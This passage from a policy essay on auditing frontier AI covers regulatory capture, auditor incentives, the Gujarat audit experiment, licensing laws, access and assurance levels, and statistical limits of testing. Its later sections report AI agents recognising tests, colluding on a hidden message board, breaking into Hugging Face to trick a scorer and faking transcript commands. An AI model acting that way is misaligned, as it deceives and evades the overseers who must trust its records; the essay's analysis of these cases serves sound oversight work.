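4. Officials can't get it quickly enough by hiring experts or demanding documents.
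5. Without it, the rules would measure the wrong things or be out of date before anyone applied them.
6. Developers must therefore help to write the guidance.

An uninformed rule could go wrong if, for example, an official required a full set of tests on every "new version" of a model without knowing that engineers save one every few hours during training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from outside industry written for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, also accepts that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise.

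The claim that officials can get the knowledge only through joint drafting is weaker. The chairs of the EU Code produced a detailed chapter by asking developers for comments and then deciding themselves what to write. Some of the chairs' own experience came from industry, so they already had some of the knowledge.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Birch's engineers know how long a biology test takes, which logs exist and how an auditor could use a model without exposing it to theft, so officials should ask them about these things. But the engineers have no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept, or how serious a broken promise must be before an auditor reports it. The argument is therefore good on evidence and secure access but weak on thresholds and materiality. It is only partly good on scope, because developers know which models exist but needn't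 decide which ones should be audited.

### The danger of capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this should be common, because an industry has a large stake in its own rules while each member of the public has only a small one. AI audit guidance fits this pattern well, since a clause that exempts small updates could save a developer millions but few voters will ever read it.

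Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting (influence over what policymakers discuss), and nine identified information management. The interviews are evidence of what informed people suspect, not a measurement of capture. Still, the expertise that is an argument for involving developers can also let them control what officials know. If only Birch knows how much testing is feasible and it tells officials that three days is the most anyone can do, officials can't check.

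Capture can also make rules too demanding. A large developer can afford a long list of audits that would ruin a smaller competitor, so it may support requirements that do little for safety. Desai worries about assessments too expensive for small firms. Samwald and colleagues let small companies comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

The Code gives mixed evidence of regulatory capture by developers. Outside evaluation stayed in the final text, which would be unlikely if developers had controlled it. But developers also kept the power to set their own risk limits and review their own compliance. That could reflect their influence or just the lack of any agreed measure of acceptable risk, and the final wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

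People also move between the organisations involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't show that anyone slanted their advice. The report discloses all three, and bodies that write audit guidance should at least do the same.

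### Limiting the developers' influence

An independent chair can ask developers for facts without letting them decide the wording. That worked reasonably well for the Code, but a chair can do little if developers threaten not to sign. Developers can bargain over a voluntary text until the last day, and drafters who want many signatories have to take their demands seriously. Meta's refusal to sign the Code shows that the threat is credible.

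Published drafts make such bargaining easier to see. Anyone who compared the first draft of the Code with the last could find the two new exceptions to outside evaluation. If the drafters also publish the comments, with reasons for accepting or rejecting them, readers can find out who asked for what. European standards committees keep their minutes secret. But openness doesn't give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments, and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules.

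That finding is a reason to give the public's representatives a part in drafting guidance as well as a chance to comment on it. The forum that advises the European Commission on the AI Act has tried something like this. In *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the Commission reports that members elected two co-chairs in November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who works for a digital rights group, represents non-commercial interests, and Catarina Santos Nunes, who works for a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. The forum only advises, however. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, went much further and proposed that public-interest groups see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. For AI audits, the right to information may be the most valuable of these, since a campaigner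 who can't see test results can't contest a developer's account of what is feasible. It would require strict confidentiality rules, and money for groups that can't spare an engineer for nine months.

An expiry date prevents outdated guidance from staying in force. The Code dates from July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It already listed large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to assess, but incidents since then give good reason to revisit the details. If the guidance simply lapsed, however, a developer that prefers no rule could delay talks on a replacement until the old text expired. It would be safer to set a review date and keep the old version in force until officials adopt a new one.

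The most important safeguard is probably an official's power to reject the jointly written text and replace it. Under the AI Act, the Commission could have issued binding common rules if the drafters had failed to finish the Code or the AI Office had found it inadequate. Developers who refused to compromise therefore risked getting a text they liked less. The White House accord has no such fallback, and Trump opposes federal legislation that might create one.

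Official supervision also matters after the guidance is drafted. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely. Explicit threats of punishment when plants made the promise didn't have the same effect, and plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. This suggests that the AI Office needs to read signatories' reports and ask hard questions, even if the taskforce of signatories is friendly.

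### The choices facing California

Ziosi and colleagues call California's SB 53 a "trust but verify" approach because developers design their own safety practices and public bodies check them. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They say that as the state puts the law into practice, it has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports.

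The level of detail in a framework matters most to whoever later audits it. Vague promises are hard to enforce, but if the state demands every technical detail, developers will have to amend their frameworks each time they improve a test, and may publish information that helps attackers. A workable compromise would be to require each commitment to name the test, when staff must run it, and who may waive it. Birch would then have had to record who cut its biologists' time and why. Developers could give useful advice on wording, but the state should decide how specific the commitments must be.

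An office that receives fifty incident reports about minor faults may miss the one about a model that got into another company's computers. The developer will usually be the first to know how serious an incident is, but it has a reason to play it down. Rather than rely on the developer's rating, California could sort reports by facts that officials can check, such as whether the model reached an outside system and how long it was there.

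A wide reading of coverage would bring in more evidence, but also paperwork from companies with little to report, and the state has limited staff to read it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation could make a framework obsolete within weeks. It would also strengthen the case for independent checking, because the developer's own staff might no longer understand every step of the work their framework describes.

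## Who appoints, pays and supervises the auditor

Precise guidance helps little if the auditor has a reason not to apply it. An auditor may discover that Birch shortened its biology testing and still call the deviation immaterial because she wants Birch's business next year. American laws and bills on AI audits require auditors to be independent, but they address some threats to independence much better than others.

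### What independence consists of

Of the threats to an auditor's independence, financial ties are the easiest to forbid. An auditor who owns shares in a developer or also sells it consulting can lose money by giving it a bad report. Arthur Andersen, for example, sold consulting to Enron while auditing it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a compliance auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would bar the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result.

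A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one without breaking any rule about money. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act bill and the White House accord all let the developer choose.

Staffing is a problem because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or would like to. An auditor who used to run Birch's testing would be judging her own work, which is why New York City's law on hiring software excludes auditors who helped build the tool. An auditor who hopes to work for Birch has an incentive to be lenient.

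Finally, an auditor may depend on repeat business. A firm that specialises in frontier AI may have only two or three clients, so it can less easily afford to lose one over a harsh report than a firm with forty can.

### The price of a truthful report

Rowan, a hypothetical audit firm, has discovered Birch's three-day test. Rowan earns $400,000 a year in profit from Birch and hopes to keep the work for five more years, which would be worth $2 million. It expects a 90 per cent chance of keeping Birch as a client after a lenient report and a 40 per cent chance after a truthful, adverse one. A lenient report therefore raises Rowan's expected profit by $1 million. But it also carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost Rowan $8 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients.

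(0.9 − 0.4) × $2,000,000 − 0.05 × $8,000,000 = $600,000

Rowan is $600,000 better off if it calls the deviation immaterial. Different rules change different terms of this sum.

| Rule | What changes | Rowan's gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | $600,000 |
| The fee can't depend on the result | Nothing, since this year's fee was the same either way | $600,000 |
| An authority assigns auditors | The report no longer affects renewal | −$400,000 |
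| Rowan must hand over to another firm after one more year | Future profit falls to $400,000 | −$200,000 |
| Someone rechecks a sample of audits | The chance of exposure rises to 20 per cent | −$600,000 |
| A false report costs Rowan its licence | The penalty rises to $25 million | −$250,000 |

The figures are invented, and many auditors would tell the truth even if it lost them money, but the calculation shows why banning result-dependent fees achieves so little by itself. It also omits the other clients that a reputation for leniency can attract, a reward that would remain even if Rowan had to give up Birch.

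For AI, the chance of exposure may be the weakest deterrent to lenient auditing. If an auditor is too lenient about a one-in-a-thousand danger, the disaster will probably never happen, so nobody will learn that she was wrong.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested several of these rules together on real auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Highly polluting plants there had been required since 1996 to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

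The old system's formal rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

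The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

1. *Assignment.* The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. *Pay.* The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. *Back-checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
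4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

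| Share of particle readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80 per cent, but some false reporting remained, as the gap between 39 and 14 per cent shows.

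Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. This is probably the most important result for AI policy, because it suggests that who the auditors are matters less than what they gain from each kind of report.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

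The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where pollution was above ten times the limit. Truthful audits changed a plant's behaviour where the plant had reason to fear the regulator's response.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of each change separately because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because plants would still have rewarded lenient auditors with repeat business.

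They tentatively estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a plant.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, which made random assignment easy. Frontier AI might have six developers and three qualified auditors. If one auditor helped to design Birch's safeguards and another employs Birch's former head of testing, only one auditor without a conflict of interest is left, so the choice can't be random. An official could still assign the auditor and publish the reasons, because Rowan's calculation depends on Birch not making the choice, however it is made.

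A new auditor would also need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a client's business. A three-year term that the developer can neither shorten nor extend would keep most of the benefit.

Back-checks would work for only part of an AI audit. Two laboratories that measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether Birch's safeguards are strong enough. Paying auditors to match a second opinion would encourage them to guess what the other expert will think. But much of a compliance audit is factual, and a second team can check whether a test took place, how long it lasted and what the model scored. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow something like this by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment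 to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Rechecking would work best if a public testing institute did it, since a rival auditor might gain from finding fault.

A central pool of money should be easier to set up for AI than it was in Gujarat, because there are few companies to collect from and they are rich. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the pool would collect $30 million annually. In June 2026, Anthropic called for government or pooled funding of evaluators, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

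Enforcement is a bigger worry. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large". If the biggest polluters in Gujarat responded to truthful audits because they feared losing their electricity, truthful audits backed by a fine of that size may change developers' behaviour much less.

### Licences, registers and voluntary designation

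American lawmakers have mostly tried to control auditors through official approval, without changing who hires them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors.

| Scheme | What an auditor needs | What officials can do about a bad one |
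|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill, IVOs | A federal licence | Revoke the licence |
| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance auditors | Demonstrated competence, but no licence | The bill sets out no procedure |
| California, SB 813 | Designation by a state agency, which is optional | Suspend or end the designation |
| California, AB 1405 | Registration from 2029 | Strike the auditor off and refer the case for enforcement |

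The federal licence is the most demanding. An applicant would have to submit its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology, as well as its methods. The Under Secretary would also have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. This requirement is odd because AI developers will pay for the organisation's assessments.

The rules on revocation are better designed. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An adverse report would thus protect the IVO, which changes Rowan's calculation. But IVOs could also respond by listing two hundred precautionary findings in a report, leaving officials unable to tell which three matter.

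Revocation is also a weak threat if there are few IVOs. The largest developers' duty to hire one would begin within a year after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If only two organisations had licences, revoking one would leave the other with a monopoly. The bill's sponsors seem to have foreseen this, because the bill would require the head of Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

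California's SB 813 is much weaker than its early publicity suggests. In July it still provided for a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and a higher one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for medicine, finance, transport and everything else. Late amendments removed the commission. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

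The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no company has to hire an IVO. A company that does hire one can pay it directly at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

California's AB 1405 has more force. From 1 January 2029, it requires anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law to register. Under the final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), an auditor must describe its methods to the state, keep its records for ten years and tell the client what it couldn't examine. It can't audit its own work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter at the client within the past 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and an audit firm can't punish an employee for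 reporting it.

Registration doesn't test auditors' competence, however. The state publishes what they write about themselves, with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditors. Accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the law's, which is sensible if those rules are as strict for AI work as they are for company accounts.

Lawmakers also dropped a useful safeguard from AB 1405. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars her from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so Birch's auditor could accept a job at Birch the day after she delivers her report. For someone with rare skills, that job may be worth far more than any audit fee.

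The register may have little to do at first, because California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Trade associations had argued against AB 1405 partly on the ground that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. That is fair, but firms won't invest in a profession that has no clients. A register at least gives a later audit requirement something to build on. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

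Virginia considered licensing IVOs but ordered a study instead. As introduced, HB 797 would have had the state's information technology agency license them with help from an advisory board, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The final Act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs was feasible, including whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough. If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider licensing. It is sensible to study measurement before licensing, because IVOs would need working measurements to do the job they were licensed for.

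Anthropic has moved away from licensing evaluators in its written proposals. Its June framework listed "exploring a licensing system" as one way to increase the supply of evaluators. The draft bill it was circulating in Congress by October did not include a licence for them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without a licensing system, officials could not respond to an evaluator who is repeatedly too lenient by revoking its licence.

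The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts professional training first. It treats formal accreditation of audit firms as premature and starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. This should make auditors more competent over time, but it does little to stop a competent auditor from being lenient to keep a client.

Under all of these schemes, the developer still chooses its auditor. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification, yet they still reported most plants as clean. Licensing may work better if officials actually revoke licences, but this evidence suggests that assigning auditors, paying them from a common pool and rechecking their work would improve audits more than approval alone.

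### Public or private auditors

An authority could avoid the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit by doing the audits itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They looked separately at who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

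Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the danger to outsiders was large and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. At nuclear plants, for instance, public bodies and plant staff collect the evidence on cybersecurity, and public bodies judge it. Private auditors have an advantage where there are many companies and the work is more routine, because they can expand faster.

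Frontier AI has most of the features associated with auditing by public bodies, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight would do most of the governance and security audits, and most of the tests that need only a model's answers. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for their share of the work.

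The study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division succeeds. It assumes an arrangement is effective if it suits the industry's conditions. Some of its measures are also crude, such as using the number of news search results to gauge how much the public cares. The comparison is therefore a good guide to what is normal in dangerous industries, but weak evidence that public auditors catch more faults.

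Public auditors have weaknesses too. Brundage and colleagues worry about lower salaries and political pressure, and public examiners may also want jobs at the companies they examine. But a government employee doesn't lose next year's contract by writing an adverse report, and so lacks a major incentive to go easy on the company.

As a middle course, an authority can appoint and pay a private firm. Stein and colleagues treat this as a separate type and expect such auditors to compete on quality, because the authority decides whether to use them again. Auditors chosen by the company have a reason to compete on leniency. The Gujarat experiment supports their expectation. A country with a small AI institute could adopt this arrangement sooner than it could hire several hundred specialists. The case for using public staff is stronger for a few tests, such as those that reveal how to make a weapon,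 because fewer people would see the results.

### Should auditors be safe from lawsuits?

The FRONTIER Act bill would give licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could generally sue the IVO in federal or state court only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed its legal duties and the official rules would automatically be protected from liability.

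Under this protection, an IVO that carelessly overlooked an obvious fault would owe the victims nothing. Even if the IVO had lied, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue it, because nobody was physically hurt. The IVO could still lose its licence.

The argument for immunity is that the risk of liability could deter competent firms from auditing. A catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, while an audit firm might have assets of $10 million, and insurers have no record of past claims from which to set a premium. A competent firm might reasonably decline the work, or qualify its report so heavily that nobody could rely on it. The largest developers would then be legally required to hire an IVO but unable to find one.

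These concerns justify some protection, but less than the bill provides. If damages and legal costs make up $3 million of the $8 million Rowan stands to lose over a false report, immunity would cut the penalty to $5 million, and Rowan would gain $750,000 from leniency instead of $600,000. A lawsuit can also uncover facts that an official missed, since the victims' lawyers have a strong reason to look for them.

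A cap on damages would deal with most of the problem. A firm with $10 million can't pay more than that, so liability above that amount frightens auditors a lot without deterring them much further. If Congress limited damages for carelessness to a few times the audit fee, insurers could price the risk and auditors would still have something to lose. Congress could leave damages for deliberate lies uncapped, for property damage as well as injury.

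Shielding the developer from liability is a different and worse idea. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given a developer some protection in injury lawsuits if a private body had certified its AI. Critics objected that certifiers competing for business could in effect sell companies legal protection. In Rowan's terms, clients would pay more for a clean report because it would help them in court, and auditors would be more tempted to supply one. The final law drops this protection. A court may consider that an audit took place, but a developer sued over an accident still has to defend what it did.

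## What auditors must see, and how sure they can be

The less a developer shows its auditor, the more her report relies on what the developer tells her. Even an auditor with no financial reason to please Birch won't find out about its three-day biology test if Birch never shows her the dated records.

### Kinds of access

Suppose the audit firm Rowan is examining Birch's newest model and no longer has to worry about repeat business. Birch could give Rowan access in several ways.

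| Access | What Rowan can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model answers the questions Rowan thinks of | Failures that none of those questions trigger |
| Model internals, meaning the parameters and the calculations between input and output | Whether a targeted attack or a little retraining defeats the safeguards | What Birch's staff do with the model |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped the model, and which tests Birch ran | Anything Birch didn't record |
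| Staff interviews | Who shortened the biology test, and whether anyone objected | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Logs of internal use | What the model did inside Birch before release | Activity that the logs missed or that someone altered |
| Continuous presence | Decisions and changes as they happen | Activity too fast or too large for people to follow |

Queries can prove that a model has a fault. If it gives an auditor a recipe for a nerve agent, she doesn't need to see its parameters to know that it is unsafe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor who can only query the model has to search for weaknesses by trial and error. With access to its internals, she can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer.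 She can also train it briefly on new examples to find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or the model has only learned to refuse. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, code and data from outside the model, since these help explain its behaviour.

An auditor with good access may still reach only narrow conclusions if the developer sets the scope of the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations on catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's parameters.

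*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) addresses whether audit evidence is genuine, grading it from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs that the developer controls but the agent can't alter get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness holds a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that later changes can be detected. Records get 3 if protected hardware certifies them as the system produces them, which makes it hard to fabricate them beforehand. An auditor can therefore have a model's full internals and every log and still have only grade 1 evidence.

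A genuine record can also be incomplete. Rowan could have perfectly preserved logs of forty tests and still not know that Birch ran a forty-first on another computer. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the observation ran to the end.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already tell readers how thoroughly they checked by giving one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives *reasonable assurance* has gathered enough evidence to state a conclusion positively, for instance that Birch followed its framework in all material respects. An auditor who gives *limited assurance* has done less work and says only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that Birch broke the framework.

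Birch shortened the biology test for one version out of twelve. If Rowan checks the original logs for all twelve, it will find the lapse. If it picks two versions at random and otherwise relies on Birch's summary, it has a five in six chance of missing the lapse. It could then truthfully report that nothing came to its attention.

Illinois auditors will have to say whether a developer has "substantially complied". Because that is a positive statement, many readers will probably assume it gives reasonable assurance, regardless of what the auditor examined. The required description of the auditor's method and evidence will help readers who consult it.

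### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor of frontier AI took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company provides | The best existing practice |
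| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with evidence that rules out materially significant deception | Nothing that could conceal such deception | Not yet feasible |

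At AAL-1, Rowan might test Birch's model and read Birch's description of its safeguards. At AAL-2, it might also compare that description with internal decisions, interview the biologists and ask what employees did with the model before release. AAL-3 would extend the audit to everything relevant, including security and the computers Birch uses for training. At AAL-4, Rowan would have to be able to detect a second set of logs or a model that Birch trained in secret. Records of how a company allocates its computing power would help. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to these records, as well as to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

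They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They call for research and pilot audits at the two highest levels because neither the technology nor the organisations are ready. Several of the authors work for bodies that assess AI models, including METR, and so have an interest in more auditing. That makes their admission that half the scale is not yet achievable more believable.

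The levels measure only confidence in a conclusion, so even an AAL-4 compliance audit of Alder would establish only that Alder runs its biology quiz.

### What a clean test proves

Rowan runs 3,000 tests on Birch's model and the model passes them all. The result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* by asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became less than 5 per cent likely:

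(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 3,000 tests the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 in 100 | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but whether the bound is good enough depends on the kind of failure. One error in 1,000 is tolerable in a tool that suggests headlines but alarming in a safeguard against making weapons, because attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Proving a much lower rate this way is expensive. If a realistic test of an agent costs $10, three million tests cost $30 million.

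The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rowan's 3,000 prompts might be 30 basic ideas, each reworded a hundred times. If the model handles all rewordings of an idea alike, Rowan has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound rises to about one in 10.

A change in how customers use the model has a similar effect. Perhaps one test in a hundred was a long job in which the model worked alone for hours, because that matched how customers used it at the time, so only 30 of the clean tests were long jobs. For a customer who later uses the model only for long jobs, the bound is again about one in 10, rather than the one in 1,000 stated in Rowan's report.

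A model that recognises tests is a harder problem. Suppose Birch's model spots nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300 of Rowan's tests give evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound is one in 100. If it spots every test, there is no bound, and Rowan can't tell from the number of passes how often the model recognises tests. Models do reason about how people will score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that read a paper about their own test, concluded that a scorer would look through their transcripts for cheating, and researched ways to fake the transcripts.

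Once Birch updates the model, the 3,000 results describe a version that customers no longer use. The tests don't show that a small update changes little, though Rowan might reasonably assume so. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds.

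More queries won't solve most of these problems. Training records can show whether Birch trained its model on similar tests, and logs can show how the model behaves outside staged situations.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outside access is METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation wasn't a regulatory audit, but an auditor would want much the same evidence.

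OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. After they questioned how it had put the data together and reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI had them back twice in August, for six days in all. It provided:

- a copy of the agents' unsanctioned message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their written reasoning
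- conversations with nine of its researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, to analyse all this

METR took no other payment. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

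The investigators checked OpenAI's data with a method any auditor could copy. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check was worthwhile because OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

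About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since closed off, even to its own researchers, so METR couldn't question it or rerun the events. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data and trust OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked commands, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. These transcripts would score 1 at best on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

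There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. In one case, the analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysing agents had lied.

The largest limits came from the agreement. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that these questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned remedies. OpenAI covers the agents' earlier communication in May and their attack on its own infrastructure in a separate technical report, which METR didn't see before publication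 or verify.

OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions METR marked. But METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive findings. An auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

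The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which a regulator would most want to know. In July, according to The Decoder, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### The October dismissals

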